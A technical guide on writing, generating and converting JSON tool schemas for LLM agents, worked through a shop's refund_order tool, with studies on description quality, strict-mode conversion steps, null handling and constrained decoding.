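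The current design also makes the largest refund the default, because leaving out `amount` refunds the whole order. A required `refund_type` parameter with the values "full" and "partial" would be safer if the code also rejected a partial refund without an amount. The model could still choose "full" by mistake, but leaving out `amount` alone would no longer refund the whole order. Making `amount` required would be riskier, given how often the models in Tzanis and Klontzas's tests made up missing values.

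JSON Schema is poor at expressing when to use optional parameters or which combinations make sense. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* recommends example calls for this and reports that they raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90% in internal tests. But Hasan and colleagues found that removing examples from descriptions made no significant difference. For `refund_order`, one example of a full refund and one of a partial refund would be a reasonable compromise, and more would probably add little.

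### Weighing tokens against harm

Every addition takes up space in the model's prompt. In Anthropic's example, 58 tools from five servers use about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts, or roughly 950 per tool. Fox reports an average of 836 tokens for the `enum` with a description, compared with 374 for the description alone. However, her figure for "schema size" also rises from 862 to 1,114 tokens with the model's reasoning effort, even though the schemas stay the same. The figure must therefore include other tokens, so it is unclear how many tokens an `enum` combined with a description actually uses.

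Adding detail to a single tool's schema usually costs little compared with the harm it could prevent. An extra 100 tokens in `refund_order` would add a million input tokens over 10,000 requests. At an assumed price of $3 per million, preventing one wrong £20 refund would more than cover the cost. But a lookup tool is a better choice than an `enum` of several thousand product codes, which the client would send with every request.

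Harm also depends on whether anyone would notice the error and be able to reverse it. If a tool only displays an order's status, a clear description and basic types may be enough, since the customer can correct a wrong order number. A refund to the wrong person may go unnoticed and be hard to recover, which justifies the pattern, the limit and the checks in the code. If two versions of a definition both seem reasonable, the shop should test them on its own customers' requests. Liu and colleagues found that about 100 queries from the intended task ranked different schemas fairly well, while test instructions generated from the schema alone were much less reliable.

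## Writing a schema for a tool that has only prose

A developer who has only the one-line description of `refund_order` needs to find out what inputs the tool accepts and what it does with them. The best evidence is the source code, followed by a specification of the API behind the tool, the written documentation, and the tool's responses to test calls. Someone who knows the business then has to confirm the answers, because some of them are business decisions rather than facts about the software.

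### Starting from the code

Suppose the developer finds this Python function behind the prose:

```python
def refund_order(order_id=None, customer_email=None, amount=None):
    if order_id:
        order = orders.get(order_id)
    else:
        order = orders.latest_for(customer_email)
    pence = order.total_pence if amount is None else round(amount * 100)
    payments.refund(order.payment_id, pence)
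```

The top line gives the parameter names but makes all three look optional, so a program that built a schema from that line alone would accept an empty call. The rest of the function answers most of the other questions:

| What the prose leaves open | What the code does | What the owner has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Currency and unit of `amount` | Converts pounds to pence | Whether the shop will ever refund in euros |
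| Meaning of an omitted `amount` | Refunds the full price | Whether that should be the default |
| Both an order number and an email | Ignores the email | Whether to reject such calls |
| Several orders under one email | Refunds the latest order | Whether to ask the customer instead |
| An order already refunded in part | Requests the full price again | Whether to refund only the remainder |

Reading the code shows what the tool does today, but not whether the shop wants it to do that. Refunding the latest order may be a programmer's shortcut. The definition "refunds the customer's latest order" would be accurate, but it would also turn that shortcut into a documented feature.

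### Probing a copy of the tool

If someone else hosts the server, the developer may have no code to read and will need to make test calls. As in an audit, these should run on a copy of the shop's system, with the copy connected to a payment test account. Without such a copy, it is safer to rely on the documentation and the owner.

Each test should change one thing and have a different outcome for each possible answer. To find the unit, the developer can send `"amount": 5` for a £20 order and check whether the payment account records a refund of £5 or 5p. An amount of 2000 would be a worse choice, because a rejection could mean that it exceeds the price or that something else is wrong. To find out which order an email selects, the developer can create a customer with three orders at different prices, giving the latest order the middle price. The payment record is better evidence than the tool's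 reply, which might be "Refund complete" in every case.

Probing reveals only the behaviour that the tests trigger. If every test order costs £20, the developer won't discover that the tool rejects refunds above £500.

### Confirming the answers with the owner

Suppose the owner says that the shop refunds only in pounds and that an omitted amount should refund the whole order. The owner also wants the tool to reject calls with both identifiers and to stop choosing between several orders. The developer changes the code to match, and the formal schema with its `oneOf` now fits the tool. The description can be:

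> Refunds a paid order, in full or in part. Identify the order by its number or by the customer's email address, not both. If the email matches several orders, the tool refunds nothing and returns an error, so ask the customer for the order number. For a partial refund, give the amount in pounds. If you leave out the amount, the tool refunds the whole order.

The schema has to use the same parameter names as the code. Renaming `amount` to the clearer `amount_pounds` only in the schema would break every partial refund.

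### Generating tools from an API specification

Many tools are thin wrappers around a web API that already has a machine-readable specification. In *From REST to MCP*, Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025) studied official MCP servers from companies with a documented public API. Of the 114 servers whose tools they could list, 88.6% relied on that API for some or all of their tools.

Their program AutoMCP turns an OpenAPI specification into an MCP server. It replaces each reference with the definition it points to, works out how the API checks identity, and creates one tool per operation. The tool's name, description and schema all come from the specification. The researchers applied it to 77 APIs and ran 2,190 of the generated tools. In total, 76% worked, and 59 of the APIs had no failures. They traced the failures to five faults in the specifications:

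| Fault | Example and fix | Tools affected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing login method | Apaleo's specification lacked the address that issues access tokens; add it | 416 |
| Unusable base address | ADP's had the placeholder `{{service-root}}`; put in the real address | 149 |
| Undocumented header or token prefix | Notion requires a version header; declare it | 121 |
| Operation wrongly marked as public | Notion's page lookup needs a login; remove the exemption | 24 |
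| Wrong parameter type | GitLab's project ID was an integer; make it a string | 4 |

Some tools had more than one fault, so the last column adds up to more than the 524 failures. Nearly all the faults concern the connection to the API. Only four tools failed because of a parameter's type, which is encouraging for anyone copying types from a specification. But the researchers' prompts named the tool to call and supplied valid values, so the test didn't check whether a model could work out those values from the generated definition. For example, a `refund_order` definition that gave no unit for `amount` would have passed.

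Mastouri and colleagues also built a repair step that compares the specification with the company's documentation and has GPT-4.1 correct any mismatch. This raised the success rate to 94.2%. More than half the gain came from two large APIs, Stripe and GitHub, where one correction fixed every failing tool. The repairs also broke 10 working tools.

Three of the 19 repairs were wrong. In two cases, the documentation gave no usable address, and the model filled in `https://api.example.com` instead of leaving the address blank. A developer will notice an invented web address because the first call fails, but an invented currency unit may not cause an error.

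Generating a tool for every operation also produces too many tools. The official servers cover a median of 19% of the operations in their companies' specifications, and they usually leave out those that delete data or manage permissions. AutoMCP can filter out such operations and merge an operation that lists items with one that fetches a single item, but this only reduced the total from 8,890 tools to 6,768. A shop that generates tools from its own API should first choose the few operations its support agent needs.

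### Extracting parameters from documentation

Some APIs have only ordinary web pages as documentation. In *ToolFactory*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to extract each operation's address, description and parameters from such pages. Their program then calls each resulting tool with example values. It keeps the tool if the call succeeds and GPT-4o judges that the response is neither empty nor an error message.

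The test set had 34 documents describing 117 operations, and 26 of the generated tools passed. Only 50 passed when the researchers built the tools from human-checked reference annotations, so more than half failed even with a careful reading of the documentation. The model's tools failed mainly because of wrong parameter values. Current models are much stronger and would probably extract more, but they can't extract a valid value that the page doesn't contain.

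To fill such gaps, Ni and colleagues borrowed values from similar parameters of tools that already worked. They tested this on 92 tools for research on glycans, a class of sugar molecules, after hiding the information about valid values. Borrowing found working values for 33 tools, compared with 17 for GPT-4o's guesses. The method keeps trying values until one works, which is reasonable for a database search but not for `refund_order`, where each successful call issues a refund. A working value also doesn't establish what the parameter means, since `refund_order` could accept 20 whether the unit is pounds or pence.

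Dunkel (2026), in *DADL*, has the model write a short description file for each API instead of code. One shared program reads all the files and makes the requests. Part of a file for the shop might look like this:

```yaml
tools:
  refund_order:
    method: POST
    path: /refunds
    access: dangerous
    description: "Refund an order in full or in part"
hints:
  refund_order:
    amount: "In pounds. Leaving it out refunds the whole order."
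```

The `access` label marks operations that are destructive or hard to reverse, so the shared program can require extra permission for them. The `hints` hold facts that the official documentation omits, and the program adds them to the description the model receives. At about 13 lines per tool, the format is short enough that an owner who doesn't program can check it.

Dunkel reports that a model can usually draft a usable file from an API's documentation, with one to three rounds of corrections for unusual APIs, and that a new API takes less than an hour. A public collection had 1,833 tools for 20 services in April 2026. These figures show that the format is practical, but Dunkel did not measure errors in the files and leaves open whether hints improve tool use.

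### Revising a description after trial calls

Once a tool has a definition, a model can revise it using the results of trial calls. DRAFT, an early method, repeatedly calls a tool, studies the result and rewrites the documentation. According to *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), it decides when to stop for each tool separately, to avoid redundant updates. EasyTool, another early method, condenses documentation into a fixed template without calling the tool.

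*DOCSCHISEL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revises tool documentation using an agent's failures on whole tasks. A program runs the agent on requests with known answers, and a model looks for the part of the documentation that might have caused each failure. The model then adds, removes or rewrites that part, and the program runs the agent again. After five rounds, the program keeps the version that scored best on a separate set of requests.

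On 74 tools, this raised the task success rate by an average of 95.89% over the original documentation. That is a relative increase, so a rise from 20% to 39% would count as 95%. The choice of rewriting model can matter a great deal. In data analysis, one of the nine task areas, a GPT-4o agent reached 56.25% when Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the documentation, but 21.25% when GPT-4o rewrote it.

The new documentation led to much higher success rates than DRAFT's at almost the same length, an average of 189 tokens per tool, so added text alone does not explain the improvement. Lu and colleagues also added or removed one kind of information at a time. Stating the conditions for calling a tool helped a GPT-4o agent in all three task areas they show, by 0.75 to 11.25 percentage points. Other effects depended on the model. Removing the labels that mark parameters as optional hurt GPT-4o and GLM-5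 but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate by 7.5 points. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but a description tuned for one model needs retesting before a different model uses it.

Five rounds may be more than a shop needs. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) reports that one rewrite produced most of the available improvement in a production system, when the rewriting model had examples of requests that the system had wrongly matched or missed. That study measured whether the system chose the right skill, so it doesn't show that one rewrite is enough to get `amount` right. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) extracts rules from both successful and failed attempts and adds them to each description.

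### What a fuller description gains and costs

Hasan and colleagues found weak descriptions in almost every MCP tool they audited, so they tested whether filling the gaps would help agents. They used MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six domains, with 202 tools from 18 servers. Programs check each task's result, and a task succeeds only if it passes every check.

GPT-4.1 mini first expanded each tool's description. The researchers had found that a model can't reliably invent realistic examples or know all of a tool's limitations, so they ran the tools themselves. They sent each tool at least one request that should work and one that should return an error or nothing. For example, a Yahoo Finance tool returned an empty result when asked for share prices with the same start and end date. GPT-4.1 mini then used the records of these calls to write the final description, with a purpose,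 guidelines, limitations, parameter explanations and examples.

| Model | Success, original | Success, expanded | Steps, original | Steps, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

Task success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, and the number of steps rose by a median of 67.46%. Success rose in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and domain and fell in 4. The most consistent gains were in finance, where success rose by 15 to 32.5 points for all four models.

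The researchers ran only Qwen3-Next with both sets of descriptions, so its comparison is the cleanest. They took the other three models' original results from the benchmark's paper, so differences in setup could account for part of the change in those models. Two of the four declines were in web search, where the new runs also used a different search server. Qwen3-Next gained 5.6 points and took fewer steps, although its descriptions were shorter than the others' and left out examples and parameter explanations to fit its context window. The evidence is therefore stronger for the gain in success than for the increase in steps.

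Hasan and colleagues then removed parts of the descriptions in five of the combinations. This table gives the success rates for three versions:

| Domain and model | All parts | No examples | Purpose and guidelines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-4.1 | 57.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% |
| Navigation, GPT-4.1 | 31.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Code repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 18.2% | 21.2% | 18.2% |
| 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | 21.1% | 21.1% | 15.8% |
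| Web search, GLM-4.5 | 18.2% | 12.7% | 12.7% |

Removing the examples made no statistically significant difference, so they are the first thing to cut when space is short. But the domains average fewer than 40 tasks each, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. No version was best in every domain. The short version's ten-point lead in finance amounts to only a few tasks, and it did much worse in navigation.

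### Why more text can make a tool worse

Extra text helps only if it gives the model useful information. In the finance tests, the guidelines for the share-price tool included an instruction to set the end date one day later than expected, because of how the tool handles dates. The generated limitations for the same tool included the warning that "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability". Hasan and colleagues suggest that such sentences create doubt and weaken the useful advice around them. This explanation is plausible but untested, since they arrived at it by reading the descriptions after seeing the scores.

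Longer descriptions use more tokens and can prompt the model to do more checking. Some tasks in the benchmark failed even though they passed at least 80% of their checks, often because the agent reached its step limit.

A false description is more dangerous than a vague one. If the description of `amount` gives no unit, a careful model may check with the customer or look for a clue elsewhere. If a generated schema wrongly gives the unit as pence, the model has no reason to check. It will convert £20 to 2000, and the shop's code, which expects pounds, will try to refund £2,000.

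A generated constraint can also block correct calls. If the documentation shows only order numbers such as A-1042, a model might add the pattern `^A-[0-9]+$`. If the shop's telephone orders start with B instead, the agent cannot refund them by order number.

To reduce these risks, the developer can ask the model to cite a line of code, a passage of documentation or a test result for every unit, default and limit, and to write "unknown" where it has none. A model can cite a source that doesn't support its claim, so someone still has to check the sources. For `refund_order`, that check should start with the unit of `amount` and the effect of leaving it out. The developer should send every "unknown" to the owner and keep the tool disabled until the owner has answered those that affect how much the shop refunds or who receives the money.

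## Converting a schema into a form the model API accepts

A schema can be valid, clear and accurate but still contain keywords that a model API rejects. Software between the tool server and the API can rewrite the schema to remove them. Most rewrites lose information, so the converter should keep the original schema and a record of its changes. The record is needed to translate the model's arguments back into the form the tool expects, and the original schema is needed to check them.

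### The steps in order

For a strict mode, a full conversion has nine steps:

1. Save a copy of the original schema.
2. Replace each `$ref` that points inside the schema with the definition it points to.
3. Replace any schema that is just `true`, which accepts any value, or `false`, which accepts none. Give a `true` parameter a list of ordinary types, and delete a `false` one.
4. Merge the parts of each `allOf`, and rewrite `oneOf` and `anyOf` in a form the API accepts.
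5. Add a `type` to every schema that still lacks one, and `items` to every array.
6. Turn lists of types, such as `["string", "null"]`, into `anyOf`, or the reverse, if the API accepts only one of these forms.
7. Set `"additionalProperties": false` on every object.
8. Add every optional parameter to `required` and allow it to be `null`.
9. Remove any other unsupported keywords and copy their meaning into the description.

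The target API determines which steps apply. OpenAI's strict mode requires steps 7 and 8. Anthropic's requires step 7 but accepts optional parameters, so skipping step 8 preserves more of the schema. For Gemini, LangChain's Elixir library reverses step 7 by removing `additionalProperties`, because Google's parser rejects any request that contains an unrecognized keyword.

Some rewrites do not change which values a schema accepts. A `const`, which allows a single value, can become an `enum` with one entry, and `oneOf` can become `anyOf` if no value can match two branches.

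Step 7 does not preserve the meaning of an object that accepts any property names, such as a `metadata` parameter, because the model could then send only `{}`. Effect, a TypeScript library, avoids this by turning such an object into a list of name-value pairs and decoding the model's answer back into an object.

Step 8 needs extra care when a parameter has an `enum`. OpenAI's guide shows a temperature unit that may be a string or `null`, but its `enum` lists only "F" and "C". Under JSON Schema rules, `null` fails that schema because the `enum` doesn't include it. A converter should add `null` to the `enum` and test that the API accepts it.

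### Why the order matters

Running the steps in a different order can change a schema's meaning without causing an error. Hurd's *add JSON schema sanitization for MCP tools* describes a 2025 converter for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It adds a `type` to any schema without one, inferring it from the other keywords and defaulting to `string`. Because the converter doesn't resolve references first, a parameter that consists only of a `$ref` to a number has no keywords to infer a type from, so it becomes a string.

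The same converter correctly infers that `{"maximum": 500}` describes a number. If an earlier step had removed `maximum`, the converter would have inferred a string. A converter should therefore remove unsupported keywords last. The Python library zerodep resolves references, merges `allOf`, simplifies unions and only then strips keywords.

A converter should also resolve references before it collapses unions. *schema sanitizer*, a module from the Hermes agent, handles parameters that accept either a shared definition or `null` and default to `null`. Collapsing that union leaves a `default` beside a `$ref`, and some services reject any keyword next to a `$ref`. Replacing the `$ref` first avoids this problem.

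The converter has to merge the parts of an `allOf` before it sets `additionalProperties` to `false`. Suppose the shop builds `refund_order` with an `allOf` in which one part declares the identifiers and the other declares `amount`. If the converter sets `additionalProperties` to `false` on each part first, the first part forbids `amount` and the second forbids `order_id`.

### Recursive schemas

Step 2 would never finish on a schema that refers to itself. The shop might have a product search in which a filter can contain other filters, as in "red, and either small or medium". A converter has to detect the loop and choose what to do:

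| Option | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Keep the `$ref` | Works only if the API accepts recursion, as OpenAI's strict mode does and Anthropic's does not |
| Replace the inner filter with a plain object | The model gets no description of what goes inside |
| Copy the definition to a fixed depth | The model can't write deeper filters, and the schema grows |
| Refuse to convert | The model can't use the tool |

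gogakoreli's proposed change to MCP's TypeScript kit replaces the repeated part with `{"type": "object"}`. By itself, that accepts any object. But if a client later applies step 7, the model can send only `{}`, so every inner filter will be empty. Effect refuses to convert recursive schemas for Anthropic, which at least makes the problem visible. For the shop's search, two or three copied levels would probably cover what customers ask for. If not, the client can send the tool without strict mode.

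### Running `refund_order` through the steps

To give the converter more to do, suppose the shop has moved its money format into a shared definition and capped refunds at £500:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Order number, e.g. A-1042."
    },
    "customer_email": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Email address on the order."
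    },
    "amount": {
      "$ref": "#/$defs/money",
      "description": "Partial refund. Leave out to refund the whole order."
    }
  },
  "oneOf": [
    { "required": ["order_id"] },
    { "required": ["customer_email"] }
  ],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "$defs": {
    "money": {
      "type": "number",
      "maximum": 500,
      "description": "In pounds, e.g. 12.50."
    }
  }
}
```

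For OpenAI's strict mode, the result is:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {
      "type": ["string", "null"],
      "description": "Order number, e.g. A-1042. To leave this out, send null."
    },
    "customer_email": {
      "type": ["string", "null"],
      "description": "Email address on the order. To leave this out, send null."
    },
    "amount": {
      "type": ["number", "null"],
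      "maximum": 500,
      "description": "Partial refund. Leave out to refund the whole order. In pounds, e.g. 12.50. To leave this out, send null."
    }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "customer_email", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `amount` parameter had one description next to the `$ref` and another inside the definition, and a converter that kept only the first would have lost the word "pounds". Strict mode also makes the model send all three parameters, so it could no longer follow the instruction to leave out `amount`. The added sentence about `null` fixes this.

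Anthropic's strict mode needs fewer changes to the parameters. All three can stay optional, but `maximum` must be removed. Some of Anthropic's SDKs have helpers that make this kind of change for structured answers, which have the same schema limits as strict tools. The helpers remove the limit and add text such as `{maximum: 500}` to the description. Some then check the model's answer against the original schema. At least one, `jsonSchemaOutputFormat()` in TypeScript, does not, so the limit holds only if the model follows the description. The Java SDK instead rejects any schema that contains an unsupported limit.

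### Losing the "id or email" rule

Neither strict mode accepts the top-level `oneOf`, so the converted schema no longer requires exactly one identifier:

| Identifiers with a value | Original schema | Converted schema |
|---|---|---|
| Order number only | Valid | Valid |
| Email only | Valid | Valid |
| Both | Invalid | Valid |
| Neither | Invalid | Valid |

The converter can add "Give exactly one of `order_id` and `customer_email`" to the tool's description. Most capable models will probably follow that instruction, but strict mode won't enforce it. Breaking such a rule can have worse consequences than a wrong refund. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a bank's transfer tool that uses `oneOf` to separate internal transfers, which need two account numbers, from wire transfers, which need international bank codes. Without the rule, a call could combine fields from both types of transfer.

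Both strict modes allow `anyOf` inside a parameter, so a more ambitious converter could keep the rule by moving the choice down a level:

```json
"order": {
  "anyOf": [
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "order_id": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["order_id"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "customer_email": { "type": "string" } },
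      "required": ["customer_email"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  ]
}
```

Each branch forbids the other's parameter, so no value can match both, and `anyOf` is as strict as `oneOf` was. The client then has to move the chosen identifier back to the top level before calling the tool. Because the model and the server now use different layouts, an error message from the server may refer to a parameter in a place where the model never put it. If the shop controls the tool, it would be simpler to split it into two, one for each identifier.

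A converter can also reject a schema. RactoGateway, a Python library, raises an error when a schema contains a compound keyword that it can't remove without changing the meaning. This is inconvenient for a user who just wants the tool to work, but it is a sensible default for a tool that moves money.

### When an omitted amount becomes `null`

If a customer wants a full refund, the original schema lets the model leave out `amount`. Under the converted schema, the model has to send this:

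```json
{ "order_id": "A-1042", "customer_email": null, "amount": null }
```

If the client forwards the arguments unchanged, the outcome depends on how the server handles `null`:

| Server | Result |
|---|---|
| Validates against the original schema | Rejects the call, because `null` is neither a string nor a number |
| Python code that checks `amount is None` | Refunds the whole order |
| JavaScript code that checks `amount === undefined`, then multiplies by 100 | Tries to refund zero, because JavaScript treats `null * 100` as 0 |

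The shop's Python function would still work correctly, but only because Python represents a missing argument and a JSON `null` the same way here. A server that validates its inputs, as MCP requires, would reject every converted call, including partial refunds, because at least one identifier is always `null` in a correct call. The `oneOf` fails too, because `required` checks only whether a name is present, and both names always are.

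The client should therefore remove the nulls that the conversion introduced:

```python
def restore(arguments, made_nullable):
    return {
        name: value
        for name, value in arguments.items()
        if not (value is None and name in made_nullable)
    }
```

The `made_nullable` list holds the names of the parameters that step 8 changed. For nested objects, it would have to hold full paths instead. The function turns the call above into `{"order_id": "A-1042"}`, which the original schema accepts.

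The list matters because some tools treat `null` and an absent parameter differently. A tool that updates an order might delete the delivery note if `note` is `null` and keep it if `note` is absent. Removing every null would make it impossible to delete a note. If `note` was already both optional and nullable, step 8 merges the two meanings, and they cannot be separated again even with a record. Such a tool must either have a separate parameter for deleting the note or run without strict mode.

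After restoring the arguments, the client can validate them against the saved schema, which catches a call with both identifiers before the client sends it. The server should still validate against the original schema, since it can't assume every client does this. Effect similarly treats the schema it sends to the provider as a possibly looser copy and decodes the answer with the original.

### What existing converters drop

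Four converters for coding agents and AI frameworks take very different approaches. This table shows what each would do to the version of `refund_order` with the shared money definition:

| Converter | Likely result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex, 2025 | `oneOf` and `maximum` disappear, and `amount` becomes a string |
| mux, December 2025, with OpenAI models | `maximum` disappears, but `oneOf` stays and the API may still reject the tool |
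| Gemini CLI, August 2025 | The client leaves out the tool, because `amount` has a `$ref` but no `type` |
| Llama Stack, 2025 | The schema stays intact, and the API may accept or reject it |

The Codex converter discards the most. Its internal format stores only a description for a string or number, so lists of allowed values and limits are lost along with the `oneOf`. It also changes `integer` to `number`, although OpenAI supports both, and replaces a schema of `true` or `false` with a string type. An array without `items` becomes a list of strings, which is wrong for a tool that expects a list of quantities. Codex sent these tools without strict mode, so the model's arguments were not guaranteed to match even the reduced schema. Codex also failed to parse a tool if `additionalProperties` held a schema instead of `true` or `false`, until Griep (2025) fixed this in *handle JSON Schema in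 additionalProperties for MCP tools*.

ibetitsmike added the converter to mux, a program from the company Coder for running coding agents, after OpenAI rejected a tool with the message that `minLength` "is not permitted". The converter removes `minLength` and 18 other keywords, including `pattern`, `format`, `maximum` and `default`, and the change makes no mention of copying them into descriptions. It applies only to OpenAI models, so other models still get the full schema. But OpenAI's current guide lists `pattern`, `format` and `maximum` as supported, except for fine-tuned models. A fixed list of forbidden keywords goes out of date, and an old list removes protection that the API would now provide. Each list needs a date and an occasional test.

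jakemac53 (2025) wrote the filter for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. It checks that every parameter and array item has a `type`. If one doesn't, the client skips the tool and asks the user to report the problem to the server's owner. The filter changes nothing, so it can't corrupt a definition, but it can leave out a tool that a small repair would have saved. An automated reviewer pointed out that the first version didn't look inside `anyOf`, `allOf` or `oneOf`.

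Meta removed schema conversion from Llama Stack, its framework for building AI applications. The old code had dropped the `items` of arrays and left references unresolved. The developers concluded that conversion was unnecessary because they only passed the schema on to an API that accepted it in full. Removing the conversion is the best solution where it works, and some steps in other converters might no longer be needed either. The accompanying test is weak because it skips the check that `$defs` is preserved if the schema has none, and the test's tools take plain dictionaries, which may never produce any. A better test would start with a schema known to contain a reference and fail if the reference or its target were missing.

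Other projects disagree about what OpenAI accepts. Nering, in *normalize mcp tool schemas for openai compatibility*, converts lists of types into `anyOf` for Charm's agent library. IstvanBenedek, in *normalize tool schemas before OpenAI / Responses / Codex requests*, proposes converting `anyOf` into lists of types for the agent Goose. OpenAI's guide uses both forms in its examples. Nering was fixing the error "array schema missing items", so the missing `items` may have been the real fault. IstvanBenedek's conversion loses more information. In one chart tool, each value can be a number or an object with a label and a value. After conversion, the type is `["number", "object"]`, and the names of the object's fields are gone. IstvanBenedek acknowledges that schemas may become broader.

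### Converting in the server, the client or a gateway

A gateway is a program that sits between several clients and several servers. Each location gives the converter different information:

| Location | Knows the model API | Can restore nulls before the tool runs | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | No | Yes, if its code accepts the converted form | Every client of that server |
| Client | Yes | Yes | Every server the client connects to |
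| Gateway | Only if someone configures it | Yes | Every client and server behind it |

gogakoreli argues for resolving references on the server side, because clients in TypeScript, Rust, Python and Go would each need their own fix. This is a good argument for changes that do no harm with any API, such as replacing local references that aren't recursive. But the proposed fix helps only servers that generate their schemas with a particular TypeScript library, Zod, so clients would still receive references from other servers.

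The argument is much weaker for changes that suit one API and hurt another. A server's developer can't know whether to make optional parameters nullable, because OpenAI's strict mode requires it, while Anthropic limits the number of such parameters. mcp-use, a kit for building MCP servers, simplifies "a string or null" to "a string", on the grounds that MCP marks a parameter as optional by omitting it from `required`. That makes the definition easier for clients to read, and a client for OpenAI can add the `null` back.

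The client is usually the best place for conversion steps that lose information from the schema, because it has access to the API details, the model name and the strict mode setting, and it handles the model's answer before the server does. In its source file *tool schema*, the code editor Zed has two target formats, full JSON Schema and a reduced version. For the full format, Zed sets `additionalProperties` to `false` unless the schema already sets a value, to discourage models from inventing parameters.

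A gateway makes sense for a company with many clients that it can't change. The gateway has to convert the calls as well as the tool list, because otherwise the model's nulls would reach the server. If the client also converts schemas, the client and the gateway must each undo only their own changes.

A converter should always produce the same output for the same input, wherever it runs. Anthropic stores the grammar it compiles from a strict schema for 24 hours after its last use, and compiles a new one if the schema's structure changes. A converter that wrote parameters in a random order could slow down every request by triggering a new compilation. OpenAI's models write structured answers in the order of the schema, so keeping the original order lets a developer decide which parameter the model fills in first.

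### Excluding one bad tool

Some definitions will be impossible to convert, and the client must then either leave out the affected tool or reject the whole list. Existing software has often rejected the whole list, as Cursor does. McBride and Hungerford cite a similar bug in FastMCP, a popular Python kit, where a schema with a `$ref` but no `"type": "object"` broke every tool on the server.

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a client that connects over HTTP drops only the tool whose `x-mcp-header` field breaks the rules, so that one malformed definition does not stop the agent from using the others. The rule covers only this case, but the same reasoning applies to a definition that the model API would reject. jakemac53 makes this argument about Gemini CLI, where one untyped parameter made the entire program unusable.

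Leaving out a tool is also risky, because the model isn't told that the tool exists. If `refund_order` is missing and `cancel_order` is still there, the model might cancel an order to get the customer's money back. A warning in the client's log won't prevent that. The client should report the missing tool to whoever runs the agent, and the shop could list the tools its agent needs and keep the agent from starting if one is absent. During testing, any excluded tool should count as a failure, so that someone fixes the definition before release.

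Before excluding a tool, the client can try sending it without strict mode. This gives up the guarantee that the model's arguments will match the schema, but it may keep the tool available. That is usually a good trade for an order-status lookup, but it is acceptable for `refund_order` only if the server validates every call.

Tools with no parameters are a common case where it is better to make a small change to the schema than to exclude the tool. MCP recommends a closed object without `properties`. Several bug reports showed that OpenAI's API may require an empty `properties` object. According to LangChain, Google's API rejects an empty `properties` object, so the client has to omit the parameters. All three forms describe the same tool, so the client can use whichever one the API accepts without losing information.

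### Remote references and oversized schemas

Step 2 resolves only references that stay inside the schema. SEP-2106's ban on automatically fetching web addresses applies to converters too. Fetching could expose private servers, or let a hostile server exhaust the client's memory by pointing it to a huge file. Software may offer fetching as an option that is off by default. McBride and Hungerford recommend allowing only listed hosts, or at least blocking private and local addresses. They also recommend setting time and size limits and logging every address fetched.

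A converter must also avoid replacing an unresolved reference with `{}`, because the request would succeed but the parameter would accept any value. gogakoreli's change leaves remote references unresolved, so a client that receives one still has to reject the tool. If the client sent the tool anyway, Anthropic's strict mode would reject the whole request.

Replacing local references with their definitions can also make a small schema enormous. For example, a schema with 21 definitions, where each of the first 20 uses the next one twice, fits on a page. Replacing every reference produces 2<sup>20</sup> copies of the last definition, or just over a million. gogakoreli's code saves work during conversion by resolving each definition once and reusing the result, but the copies still appear when the client writes the schema out as text to send to the API.

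SEP-2106 gives no numbers for the schema limits it recommends, so the API's own limits are a reasonable starting point. A client for OpenAI's strict mode can stop expanding a schema as soon as it passes 10 levels of nesting or 5,000 properties, since the API would reject it anyway. The client has to count during the expansion, because a check at the end would come too late to prevent it from running out of memory.

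## Constraining the model's arguments and recovering from rejected calls

After an API accepts a tool definition, the model can still write bad arguments. Strict mode prevents some of them through constrained decoding. For the rest, the server has to reject the call and return enough information for the model to correct it.

### How constrained decoding works

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the sampler picks one. In constrained decoding, the sampler first rules out every token that would break the schema, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again.

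Here is a cut-down schema for `refund_order`:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string" },
    "amount": { "type": "number" }
  },
  "required": ["order_id"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Suppose the model is writing a call to refund £20. Ignoring spaces, the sampler treats the next token like this:

| Text so far | Allowed next | Example of a blocked token |
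|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `{` | `Sure` |
| `{` | `"` | `}`, because `order_id` is required |
| `{"order` | `_id` | `Id` |
| `{"order_id":` | `"` | `1042` |
| `{"order_id":"A-1042` | More text, or a closing `"` | A line break |
| `{"order_id":"A-1042"` | `,` or `}` | `:` |
| `{"order_id":"A-1042","` | `amount` | `reason` |
| `{"order_id":"A-1042","amount":20` | More of the number, or `}` | `,` |

The sampler has to keep track of its place in the schema because what can follow a character depends on where it appears. After the quotation mark that closes the value `A-1042`, the model can only add another parameter or finish the object, but after the one that closes the name `order_id`, it can only write a colon.

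The sampler blocks an undeclared key such as `reason` at its first token, because `amount` is the only name left. With a near miss such as `orderId`, the model can write `order` but not `Id`. Once the call has both parameters, the sampler also blocks the comma, so the model can't begin another name.

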